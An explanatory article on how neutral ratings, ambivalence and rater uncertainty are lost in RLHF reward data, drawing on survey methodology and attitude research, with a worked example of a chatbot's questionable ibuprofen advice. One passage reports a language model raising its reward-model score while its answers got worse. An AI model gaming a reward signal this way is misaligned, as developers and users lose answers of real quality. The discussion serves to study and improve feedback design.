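# Neutral ratings, ambivalence and uncertainty in human feedback for AI

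## Ratings in AI training and the states behind a neutral answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots, on the judgements that people, called raters, make of their answers. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Some raters are ordinary users, and many are paid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of workers the company engages through data platforms.

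Many judgements are neutral, such as a score of 3 out of 5 or a tie between two answers. A rater may give a 3 because they don't care, are torn between liking and disliking the answer, can't tell whether it is correct, have no opinion, or have thought about it and find it middling. The dataset records the same 3 in each case, although these reasons would tell the developer very different things.

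### From judgement to training signal

The process starts with a prompt, which may be a user's real question or one written for training. The language model writes two or more answers to it, and a rater judges them in one of two formats. A pointwise rating scores one answer on its own, for example from 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison records which of two answers is better. Developers use many thousands of these judgements to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a score instead of predicting the next word. The reward model then replaces the raters and scores far more new answers than people could read. A training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

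According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most developers train on comparisons and keep pointwise ratings as supplementary information. Comparisons can also be graded, commonly on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale, which has no middle option. Developers commonly reduce even these finer grades to a choice of A or B before training.

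The same kind of judgement is also used to rank finished systems. On Arena, a public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena, visitors read two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one of them or for a tie, and these votes determine the models' places on a leaderboard. A neutral judgement can therefore affect both a model's behaviour and its ranking.

There are two basic ways to fit a reward model. With pointwise ratings, the usual choice is regression with a squared-error loss. If a rater gave an answer the score y and the reward model predicts r, the loss for that rating is

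(r − y)²

and fitting means adjusting the model until the total over all ratings is as small as possible. For several ratings of one answer, the best r is their mean. Five ratings of 3 give a target of 3. So do the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5.

With pairwise comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

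P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, which means raters should prefer A about 73 times in 100. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. It is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A single Bradley–Terry score therefore has no midpoint, and neutrality can appear only as a difference of zero between two answers, which the formula turns into a probability of one half.

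What counts as neutral can differ between the two formats. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then compare the same answers in pairs. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the comparison still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, so two 3s are weak evidence of a tie. That figure probably overstates how often raters preferred one answer, because the comparison form had no option for "equally good" and raters without a preference had to pick a side. The researchers also kept only the three most similar verdicts out of three to five. If five raters each chose at random between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", at least three would always match, and the kept verdicts would favour one answer.

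### Five raters who all choose 3

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and asks whether he can keep taking ibuprofen for back pain that has lasted a week. In four short sentences, the chatbot expresses sympathy, explains that ibuprofen reduces inflammation, and tells him he can keep taking it for as long as his back hurts, provided he takes it with food. The reply is kind and easy to follow, but it may be bad advice, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with drugs like lisinopril, strain the kidneys. Five raters each give the reply a 3 for overall quality.

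Odile is indifferent, meaning that her positive and negative evaluations of the reply are both weak or absent. The warmth does not please her, the thin medical content does not bother her, and she would hardly notice if someone swapped the reply for another of its kind. A model can learn from her that differences of this sort matter little to people like her, but her rating of 3 is no reason to raise or lower the reply's score.

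Piotr is ambivalent, meaning that he holds a strong positive and a strong negative evaluation of the same reply at the same time. He thinks the tone is exactly right for a worried patient but the advice is reckless. If asked about each separately, he would rate the tone 5 and the advice 1. Psychologists have long distinguished his state from Odile's, and *Let's not be indifferent about robots* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) shows how easily a single scale can hide the difference. Its 45 participants, mostly students, placed robots and staplers at almost the same point on a nine-step scale from negative to positive (5.89 and 5.80), but reported far more conflicting feelings about robots (5.70 against 2.99, also out of 9). The model can't learn from Piotr's 3 that it should keep the tone or that it should change the advice, though he feels strongly about both.

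Ruth cannot judge the reply because she does not know whether the two drugs can safely be taken together, and she is aware of this. This is rater uncertainty, in which the rater lacks the knowledge or information to judge, or is unsure of the judgement given. The model should learn nothing about the reply from her rating of 3. The rating is useful mainly to whoever assigns the work, as a sign that the item should go to a pharmacist. Wang and colleagues let raters skip tasks that they could not rate effectively.

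The two halves of that definition do not always occur together. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed lay participants answers from doctors and from a language model, after physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Asked in a separate experiment to tell which answers came from a doctor, they were right about half the time, and their stated confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. People like these know no more about medicine than Ruth does, but they do not share her doubt. They would probably have given the ibuprofen reply a 4 or a 5. Such a rating is a harder problem than an honest midpoint, because the data would not show that they were unable to judge the reply.

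Hamid has no opinion. He is working through a long queue, has never considered what he wants from a chatbot that gives medical advice, and enters 3 because he cannot submit the page without a number. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a non-attitude. His case resembles both Ruth's and Odile's. A leaflet from the pharmacy would settle Ruth's rating, but Hamid has no view yet for it to correct. Odile's lack of interest is a real and fairly steady reaction, so she would probably enter 3 again next month, while Hamid might as easily enter 2 or 4. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report a rater who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They recommend that developers exclude such responses or give them less weight.

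Finally, Joan gives a 3 because she thinks the answer deserves it. She has read hundreds of replies of this kind and knows the rating guidelines. She finds this one somewhat helpful and somewhat incomplete, and could explain why she didn't give it a 2 or a 4. Hers is the only 3 that fits the assumptions behind the squared-error loss, that the number measures a quality of the answer and that the model should learn from it at full weight.

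Real raters will not always fit neatly into these categories. Ghafouri and colleagues use a different set, in which a rater may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. Piotr could appear to be doing this if he rated the reply high on a day when its kindness struck him and low on a day when he was thinking about kidneys. In a similar case they report, one rater gave a chatbot's neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. A rater may also be in two states at once, such as being unsure about the medical content and fond of the tone.

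### Rater disagreement and ambiguous prompts

Each of the five states occurs in one person judging one answer, whereas rater disagreement means that different raters judge the same item differently. If two of the five raters had scored the reply 1, two had scored it 5 and one had scored it 3, the mean would again be 3, even though none of them may have been torn. Piotr would be in conflict even if he were the only rater. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, draws a similar distinction for comparisons. It treats several raters who all choose "tie" as not disagreeing, because they share an indifference or value the two answers equally. That holds for a panel of raters like Odile or a panel like Joan. Raters like Ruth might also all choose "tie", but their agreement would show only that none of them knew any pharmacology.

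Forced comparisons make these states even harder to separate. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that when raters must choose A or B and nobody records who chose what, the votes reveal only the average direction of preference. An even split could come from raters who all waver at random, from two firm camps of equal size, or from raters who have no preference but had to choose. Averaging suits random wavering, models that adapt to the user suit firm camps, and missing preferences call for a further question or no verdict. Giving the same rater the same comparison twice reveals the camps, and an option to abstain reveals the missing preferences. But the proof puts ties, refusals, abstentions and incomparable answers in a single category. A developer using both methods would learn how many raters declined to choose but not why, and so still could not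 distinguish Odile from Ruth.

A neutral rating can also come from an ambiguous prompt. The man with the sore back did not give his age, his dose or the state of his kidneys. A pharmacist with no gap in her knowledge and no mixed feelings might still enter 3, because the reply would suit one such patient and harm another. The model should learn from her rating to ask before it advises. The rating instructions can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Raters who read the word differently will seem to differ in taste, and better instructions would fix this.

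### What a single score loses

A reward model is trained on the prompt, the reply and the number. For the ibuprofen reply, all five training examples are identical, and the squared error is the same each time. A larger or better model would predict 3 more exactly, but it could not recover the difference between Piotr and Hamid, because that information was lost when they entered their ratings.

The lost information matters once training begins. If all five raters, like Joan, firmly give a 3 to a second reply that is dry, correct and a little incomplete, the reward model will score it the same as the dangerous reply. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each reply a probability of one half of being preferred over the other. Training therefore doesn't favor the dull reply, although Piotr could have given a strong reason to prefer it if anyone had asked him.

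In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert explains that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and many other qualities, along with the rater's own psychology, into one number. Scoring these qualities separately is the obvious remedy, and *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that it helps. The researchers fitted one reward model to comparisons, using a Bradley–Terry loss, and to scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, using a squared-error loss. They then trained a small language model against it on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. Under those conditions, the language model could raise its score from several earlier reward models while the quality of its answers fell. The combined model was less vulnerable to this. However, the researchers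 measured quality with a larger reward model that itself came from human preference data, so the test cannot show whether people would have judged the answers the same way.

Attribute scores would let Piotr enter both his 5 and his 1. Ruth would still have to enter a 3 for "correctness" when she has no idea whether the answer is correct, and Hamid would just enter more 3s. A developer could in principle drop Ruth's rating, give Hamid's less weight and count Joan's in full, but would need more than five identical 3s to set those weights.

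## What people mean when they choose the middle of a scale

A developer could find out what a 3 means by asking the rater who gave it. Survey researchers have asked members of the public much the same question about "neither agree nor disagree", which is as hard to interpret as a 3 for a chatbot's reply. They have also run experiments that offer a midpoint or "don't know" option to only some respondents. Nearly all of this work concerns politics and public policy, so it cannot establish how paid raters of AI answers behave, but it gives a fair idea of what can go wrong with midpoint ratings and how often.

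### Three errors around the midpoint

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, describe three errors that a question designer has to weigh against each other. One is satisficing, which means giving an easy, acceptable answer to avoid the effort of forming an accurate one. According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, a respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, combine it into a judgement and match that judgement to one of the options. Someone who leans mildly against a policy can skip most of this work by choosing the middle. A rater who would have marked the ibuprofen reply down after a minute's thought can do the same by giving it a 3.

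Leaving out the midpoint removes this shortcut, but it forces people whose view really is in the middle to pick a side. Joan would have to rate the ibuprofen reply slightly good or slightly bad, and the data would show a leaning she does not have.

The remaining error is the hidden "don't know", where a person with no opinion chooses the middle instead of saying so. They may be answering truthfully, since someone who has never thought about the Prime Minister's performance does, strictly speaking, neither agree nor disagree that the Prime Minister is doing a good job. The usual midpoint wording fits a neutral opinion and no opinion equally well, so an analyst who treats every midpoint answer as a position halfway along the scale will misread an unknown share of them.

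A designer needs to know which error is the most common, because the remedy for one can make another worse. Removing the midpoint reveals real leanings if most people who choose it are satisficing, but it creates false ones if most have no opinion. Since the 1940s, experiments that simply offer the midpoint to half of the respondents have consistently found that more people choose the middle when it is offered. This would happen in either case, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two.

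### Asking people what their midpoint meant

Sturgis and his co-authors therefore asked people directly. In April and May 2008 the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 3,113 people face to face across mainland Britain and randomly gave each person one of three questions. People said how satisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether they agreed that the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers. Each question had five options with a "neither" in the middle. The printed card did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded that answer when people volunteered it.

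Anyone who chose "neither" got a follow-up question about why. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion on the issue, that they had an opinion "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. The last group explained their answers in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| Question | Chose the midpoint | Of these, had no opinion | Of these, were neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
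| European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 84% | 13% |
| GM foods | 27% | 69% | 26% |

The few people missing from each row gave no usable reason. Other counts in the paper imply somewhat higher shares of people without an opinion for nanotechnology (86%) and GM foods (74%). By either count, most people who chose the middle had no opinion, although they could have said "don't know" at the start, as 29% of those asked about the European Commission did.

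The error also changed what an analyst would conclude. When the researchers modelled satisfaction with the European Commission and counted every "neither" as a midpoint, men appeared significantly more satisfied than women. When they removed the hidden "don't know" answers from the scale, the difference shrank by about 40% and was no longer significant. It lost significance partly because the sample fell from 735 people to 479, but also because the estimate itself was smaller.

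People with no opinion were more likely to have first chosen the midpoint if they were interested in the subject, the opposite of what satisficing would lead one to expect. Among people with no opinion on the European Commission, 56% of those fairly or very interested in politics had first chosen the midpoint, compared with 37% of those with little or no interest. For GM foods, the figures by interest in science were 64% and 44%. The gap for nanotechnology was in the same direction but smaller, and fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers' explanation is that people who think of themselves as following politics or science feel they ought to have a view, and choose "neither" to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that they don't.

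A more innocent possible explanation is that interested people are more cooperative and stick to the options on the card, which did not include "don't know". To check this, the researchers put two of the questions to a fresh sample in October 2008 and printed "don't know" on the card for a random half. For the European Commission, the share answering "don't know" rose from 24% to 31%, but the share choosing the midpoint hardly moved (25% and 24%). For GM foods, neither figure changed much. People who use the midpoint to hide that they don't know apparently do so even when "don't know" is on the card.

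These percentages can't be assumed to hold for other subjects. The researchers chose obscure issues to find enough people without opinions, and they expect the problem to be smaller on familiar ones. The follow-up may also have inflated the count of people without opinions, because its first option, "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", was an easy reply for someone who had a faint view and wanted to get on with the interview. It also had no option for people who were torn. Three people spoke of a balance between good and bad, and the coders classed them as neutral, so ambivalence could be counted as a moderate opinion even with this careful follow-up.

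### The case that they belonged there

*Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas, 2009) had reached a much more reassuring conclusion from four national US surveys. Respondents first chose among three options, for instance whether they approved, disapproved, or neither approved nor disapproved of George W. Bush's handling of his job as President. Those who chose the middle option then said whether they leaned toward approving, toward disapproving, or neither way.

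The researchers tested how well the scale predicted answers to related questions. Someone who approves of Bush, for example, should also tend to favour higher military spending. If the middle contained satisficers with real leanings, moving them to the side they leaned toward should improve these predictions. The researchers measured how far the predicted answer moved, as a share of its full range, when the attitude went from one end of the scale to the other. Moving the leaners lowered this measure by 0.8 percentage points in an internet survey, which could be chance, and by 2.4 points in a telephone survey, which was a significant loss. Asking people at the two ends how strongly they felt, with three levels to choose from, raised it by 3.7 and 9.7 points respectively. The researchers concluded that people who had placed themselves at the midpoint "belonged there".

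The follow-up offered two directions and "do not lean either way", but not "I have no opinion". A respondent who knew nothing about the issue would truthfully say that they didn't lean, and would stay at the midpoint in every version of the scale that the researchers compared. The comparison therefore couldn't detect hidden "don't know" answers, however many there were. The study does show that few people who chose the midpoint had a useful leaning, which is good evidence against satisficing and is compatible with everything Sturgis and his co-authors found. The topics also differed. Most Americans in 2006 had some view of their President, and far fewer Britons in 2008 had one on nanotechnology.

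The telephone survey was part of the 2006 pilot of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. The pilot also included 20 cognitive interviews, in which respondents talk through how they arrive at an answer. Kowalski and Perrin (2024), in *I have to pick a percentage now*, went back to these interviews to see what people meant by "neither" and other middle answers. They distinguish the meaning a respondent wants to convey from the reasoning behind the choice of category, and they found a variety of both. They note that survey researchers have called the middle a "dumping ground" for people who are indifferent, unsure, ambivalent or unwilling to answer. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each group is, but they illustrate why one follow-up question with two or three fixed replies will miss some of these groups.

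### Odd and even numbers of options

A scale with an odd number of options has a midpoint and a scale with an even number does not, and each risks a different error. The early experiments that Sturgis and his co-authors review found different effects of leaving the midpoint out. In some, the people who would have chosen it spread evenly over the remaining options, so the balance of opinion stayed the same. In others the balance shifted, though not by much or in a consistent direction. Those experiments mostly used midpoints that stated a definite position, such as keeping the law "the same as now". People would be less likely to choose that than "neither" to mean "I don't know".

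Findings on how the number of options affects the quality of answers are mixed. *Middle alternatives revisited* also summarises a large body of work that found three-point scales less reliable than two-point scales, four- and five-point scales about equal, and seven-point scales the least reliable of all. Malhotra and his co-authors, however, found that seven-point scales predicted related attitudes best. Both results may be correct, because a scale can do better on validity (whether the answer measures the right thing) than on reliability (whether a person gives the same answer again). DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, drew on 88 publications and concluded that providing a neutral alternative affects the quality of answers, but that the evidence on a "don't know" option was too mixed to settle whether that does too.

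Sturgis and his co-authors recommend keeping the midpoint, since some people are truly neutral, and either changing its label or adding a follow-up question. But Malhotra and his co-authors found that dropping the follow-up question for people in the middle cut the time for three attitude questions from about 57 seconds to 48. Those extra seconds would accumulate for a rater who judges hundreds of answers.

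Comparisons of AI answers raise the same issue when raters must choose A or B. Suppose 70% of raters have a preference, 60% of those prefer A, and the other 30% of raters guess. The guessers split evenly, so A wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, guessing reduces the score difference between the answers from 0.41 (a 60% win rate) to 0.28 (a 57% win rate), or by about 30%. Whether that is an error depends on why the raters guessed. If they were all like Odile, to whom the two answers are much the same, the smaller difference is a fair summary of the whole group. If they were like Ruth, who can't tell which answer is medically sound, their guesses make a real difference in quality look smaller than it is.

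### The argument over "don't know"

The obvious remedy for guessing is to let people say that they don't know, but for two decades many survey organisations have declined to offer that option, largely because of *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002). The paper reports nine experiments, carried out in three household surveys, that tested two competing predictions. Leaving out the "no opinion" option should add noise to the data if people without opinions then invent answers, but it should not reduce data quality if the option mainly attracts people who do have opinions but would rather not work them out.

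The results supported the second prediction. Without a "no opinion" option, answers were just as consistent over time and just as responsive to a deliberate change in the question. The option attracted people most when they had little education, put little effort into the interview, or had reached its later questions, all of which fits satisficing. It was also more popular among people who answered secretly than among those who answered aloud, which fits the embarrassment theory, since admitting ignorance is easier when nobody is listening.

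In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) revisited the question for online panels. They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half could also answer "don't know". The researchers told both groups beforehand that they could skip any question.

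Respondents without a "don't know" option rarely skipped a question, leaving 10 of 19,240 unanswered (0.05%). Those with the option declined to give an opinion on 2,868 of 19,240 (15%). Being allowed to skip is evidently no substitute for a visible "don't know" option. Use of the option also varied by subject, from about 6% on the most familiar issues to 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. The survey later repeated some questions without the option. One respondent who had first answered "don't know" on the estate tax wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

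Respondents who could decline to give an opinion but gave one anyway were surer of it than respondents without that option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. The least certain people had probably declined, which would raise the average for the rest even if the option made nobody more certain. That would still be useful to a developer, because people would be readier to stand by the answers left in the data.

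Offering a "don't know" option had little effect on the overall balance of opinion. Among people who took a side, the average shift away from an even split was about 1 percentage point and could have been chance. The largest, on COVID vaccine mandates, was 3 points. This fits the view of Krosnick and his colleagues. On some issues, however, the shifts were larger among the 18% of respondents who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. When these people had to choose, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who still took a side wanted to keep it, a shift of about 10 points. Their answers moved by 7 points on abortion and by nearly 6 on an infrastructure bill, while those of well-informed respondents barely changed. The pattern did not appear on three of the eight issues. Forcing uninformed people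 to choose can thus distort results for that group even when the overall average shows little distortion.

Difficulty seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two camps. In experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries, Ghassim (*How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*) found that more people choose "I don't know" when questions demand more thought, and most of all on questions of fact. On factual questions, offering the option lowered the share of correct answers among all responses but raised it among people who gave an answer. This partly supports both camps, because some people who would have answered correctly chose "I don't know" instead, and a larger share of the remaining answers came from people who knew.

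### From respondents to paid raters

Rating AI answers is more like answering a survey than most data labelling is. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) distinguish fairly objective labelling, such as finding objects in a photograph, from the more subjective work of human feedback. They warn that opinion questions are especially vulnerable to the errors survey researchers know about, and that repetitive work may make labellers more prone to these errors than survey respondents are. A respondent answers many different questions about their own views, whereas a rater may be paid to judge hundreds of similar items in a row.

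The layout of a rating form can affect the labels raters give. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 paid raters to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. All five groups rated the same 3,000 tweets, but the share marked as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% and the share marked as offensive from 52% to 59%. The version that put everything on one screen, which needs the fewest clicks, produced the lowest figures for both. Language models trained on the five sets of labels inherited some of the differences. Tested on labels from all five versions, the models detected offensive language with 77% to 80% accuracy, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets. None of the versions had an "unsure" option, so the experiment shows that raters react to the form, as survey respondents do,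 but not how they would use such an option.

Many labelling tasks don't give raters a "don't know" option, though Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that the form OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is an exception. They also describe what may be the closest thing to a direct test of adding one. Researchers offered "don't know" to half of the labellers in an experiment, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes what is probably the same experiment, in which 1,007 raters labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The result is reassuring about satisficing, since few raters took the easy option. It is much less informative about whether raters who don't know hide it by choosing another label, because most people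 have some reaction to an insulting tweet. In that respect, the task is more like the question on abortion than the one on the estate tax.

Raters choose "unsure" more often when the items are harder. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, showed 480 paid raters images of handwritten digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of the raters who saw an image of ordinary handwriting answered "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for artificial images that blended two digits. Image classifiers trained on the raters' majority verdicts, from which the "unsure" answers had largely disappeared, were also less confident on the images that drew more "unsure" answers (correlations of about −0.34 to −0.47 for ordinary handwriting). This suggests that the "unsure"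 answers were at least partly due to the images, and not just to cautious or lazy raters. Because every rater had the "unsure" option, the study cannot show how they would have answered without it.

Totakura and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired freelancers to sort texts into categories, giving each text one label or none. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) examines the blanks that ten of them left among 2,999 consumer complaints. Workers left about 3% of items blank on the complaints that were easiest for a classifier, and about 17% on the hardest. But individual workers' rates ranged from 3% to 25%, although all of them had the same complaints. A blank is therefore probably more informative about the complaint when it comes from someone who rarely leaves one. Workers also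 gave some wrong labels, since their average accuracy on these complaints was about 78%, too low for blanks alone to account for the shortfall.

That last figure reflects the limit of any "unsure" option, which can only help raters who notice that they are unsure. Ruth would probably use it for the ibuprofen reply, but the lay participants in the medical study by Shekar and colleagues would not, because they were as confident when wrong as when right. Other raters may be too embarrassed to use it. They work without an interviewer watching, which should make it easier to admit ignorance, but a platform may have selected them for competence, and people paid to judge answers have a reason not to admit too often that they can't. If the British pattern carries over, conscientious raters who care about the subject are the most likely to enter a 3 when they mean "I don't know".

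None of these labelling studies had raters score chatbot answers on a scale with a midpoint, so how often a middle rating in AI feedback means "don't know" remains a guess. A developer could measure this cheaply by giving a random half of the raters a visible "I can't judge this" button and asking everyone who enters a 3 whether they had a middling opinion or none. The survey results suggest that raters would use the button most on medical, legal and technical answers, and that some would still choose the middle of the scale.

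## Rating the good and the bad separately

An "I can't judge this" button would help Ruth but not Piotr. He can judge the ibuprofen reply, but he has two verdicts on it and can give only one number. Attitude researchers ran into this problem half a century ago, when they noticed that people who felt strongly both ways about something got the same score as people who hardly cared. To fix this, they asked two questions, one about the good side and one about the bad.

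### From one scale to two

Most rating forms use a bipolar scale, which runs from negative to positive. In the semantic differential, a common type in attitude research, people mark a point between two opposite words such as "bad" and "good". In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting this scale in the middle, so that people rate the good and the bad in turn. Each half is a unipolar scale, which runs from none to much of a single quality.

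*Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017), a review of research on ambivalence, gives the wording that researchers now use. People think about the positive aspects of something and rate how positive their evaluation is, from "not at all positive" to "very positive", then do the same for the negative aspects. Some studies also tell people to ignore the negative aspects while rating the positive ones, and vice versa. On scales from 1 to 5, Piotr would give the ibuprofen reply a 5 for both its good and its bad points, and Odile would give it a 1 for both.

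The main theory behind the two scales is the evaluative space model, which the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed in 1994. In this model, positive and negative evaluation are separate processes whose strengths vary partly independently. An attitude is a point on a plane, with one coordinate for each process, and a bipolar scale reduces the two coordinates to one. Souders and Yu (2025), who defend this view in their review *Beyond the bipolar*, give the example of an excellent meal that arrives 45 minutes late. A customer might report satisfaction of 9 out of 10 with the food and dissatisfaction of 8 out of 10 with the delivery. They would expect the satisfaction score to predict whether the customer orders again, and the dissatisfaction score to predict whether the customer complains. A single overall rating would fall near the middle and predict neither very well.

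The two processes often move in opposite directions, as a bipolar scale assumes, because learning something bad about a thing usually makes people like it less. But in the model they can also rise together, or one can change alone. If a rater notices that the ibuprofen reply never mentions kidneys, her negative evaluation may rise sharply while her view of its kindness stays the same. On a bipolar scale her rating might drop from 4 to 3, just as it might if she had only come to like the tone less.

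The two processes also differ in strength. According to *The role of selective attention in the positivity offset*, mildly stirring pleasant pictures and words get higher positive ratings than equally mild unpleasant ones get negative ratings, but among highly stirring items the negative ratings are higher. Psychologists call the pattern at the mild end the positivity offset and the steeper rise in negative ratings the negativity bias. It isn't safe to assume that the offset carries over to chatbot replies, but if it does, an indifferent rater would tend to give a polite reply a 4 instead of a 3, and some raters like Odile would not be at the midpoint.

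The evaluative space grid is an attempt to get separate ratings of the good and the bad from a single mark, since asking two questions takes longer than asking one. *The representation of emotion knowledge across development* describes a version in which people mark one of 25 cells in a square, with a five-step positivity scale along one side and a five-step negativity scale along the other. In the layout that Souders and Yu use, liking is at the lower right, dislike at the upper left, indifference at the lower left and ambivalence at the upper right.

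Neither the grid nor the pair of scales has an obvious place for Ruth. She would probably mark a middling cell and look like a milder version of Piotr. Schneider and Schwarz distinguish ambivalence from uncertainty by confidence, since an ambivalent person can be quite sure of both evaluations. To tell the two apart, a form would have to ask about confidence or offer "I can't judge this" as an option.

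### Turning two ratings into one number

Researchers usually combine the positive rating P and the negative rating N into an index of ambivalence. The simple difference P − N won't do, because it is roughly what a bipolar scale already records. Kaplan's index starts from the total amount of evaluation and subtracts the part that leans one way:

P + N − |P − N|

This always equals twice the smaller of the two ratings, so a person is only as ambivalent as their weaker feeling allows. Most of the studies below use a later index, which Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published in 1995 and which halves the total but still subtracts the whole gap:

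(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

For four pairs of ratings on scales from 1 to 5, the results are as follows.

| Good points (P) | Bad points (N) | P − N | Kaplan's index | Later index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

The difference is 0 for the first three pairs, although they describe someone who is badly torn, someone with moderate feelings both ways, and someone who doesn't care. Both indices give these three different scores. The indices differ in how they score the rater in the last row, who simply likes the answer. Kaplan's index gives this rater the same score as the indifferent one, since neither has any conflict. The later index gives the indifferent rater a higher score, 1 compared with −1.

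The later index does this because, under Kaplan's index, ratings of 5 and 2 come out as ambivalent as ratings of 2 and 2 (both score 4), although someone who likes an answer very much and has one small reservation is hardly torn. The later index gives them 0.5 and 2. But it no longer runs from no conflict to much conflict. A developer who sorted raters by it would find indifferent people between those with one-sided views and those who are torn. Quite different people would also share a score. For example, ratings of 4 and 2 give 1, and so do Odile's two 1s.

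So it makes sense to store P and N and compute an index only when it is needed, because nobody can recover the two ratings from an index.

Two ratings make Piotr's 5 and 5 and Odile's 1 and 1 easy to interpret, but they don't distinguish all five raters who gave the ibuprofen reply a 3. Hamid, who has no opinion and wants to finish, may enter 3 twice, and the later index would then make him look more ambivalent than Odile. Joan may enter the same pair because she finds the reply somewhat good and somewhat lacking.

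The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose one rater gives 5 for good points and 1 for bad, and another gives 1 and 5. Each has a clear view and scores −1 on the later index. If the developer averages their ratings first, P and N both become 3 and the index becomes 3, so the raters' disagreement looks like mild ambivalence.

### Conflict that people feel

Either index measures what Schneider and Schwarz call objective ambivalence, the presence of two opposing evaluations, whether or not they trouble the person who holds them. To measure subjective ambivalence, researchers ask people directly how conflicted, mixed or indecisive they feel. The two measures can differ. Piotr may rate the reply 5 and 5 and feel no conflict, because the danger alone decides his view of it.

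How conflicted people feel depends on the situation as well as on their evaluations. Schneider and Schwarz describe people who dislike a colleague's dominance but think well of his intelligence. These people find the mixture more unpleasant when judging him as a collaborator than when judging whether he can write a good research paper, where his dominance hardly matters. It also becomes more unpleasant when they have to choose. If little depends on the decision, they may deal with the discomfort by attending only to the good side or only to the bad side until they lean one way. A rater who has to pick A or B hundreds of times a day could easily fall into this habit, and the dataset would contain the choice but not what the rater ignored to make it.

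### Pictures, words and robots that only looked neutral

Psychologists often need neutral material to compare with pleasant or upsetting material, and for decades they have used pictures that earlier participants rated near the middle of a bipolar scale. Schneider, Koole and colleagues (2016), in *Let's not be indifferent about neutrality*, tested whether such pictures are neutral by having people rate the positive and negative sides of 29 of them separately. The pictures came from the most widely used set, the International Affective Picture System. They differed widely in how much ambivalence they produced, and the more ambivalent people were about a picture, the more emotional arousal they reported. *Is "Neutral" Really Neutral?* (2023) found much the same for a standard list of English words, where words with similar midpoint ratings varied markedly in ambivalence.

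It is easy to believe that people have mixed feelings about a wolf, which is both beautiful and frightening. But pictures of a chair and a mug also produced ambivalence, which is harder to believe. Some people may have had nothing against the mug until they were asked about its bad points, in which case the separate question created part of the measured ambivalence.

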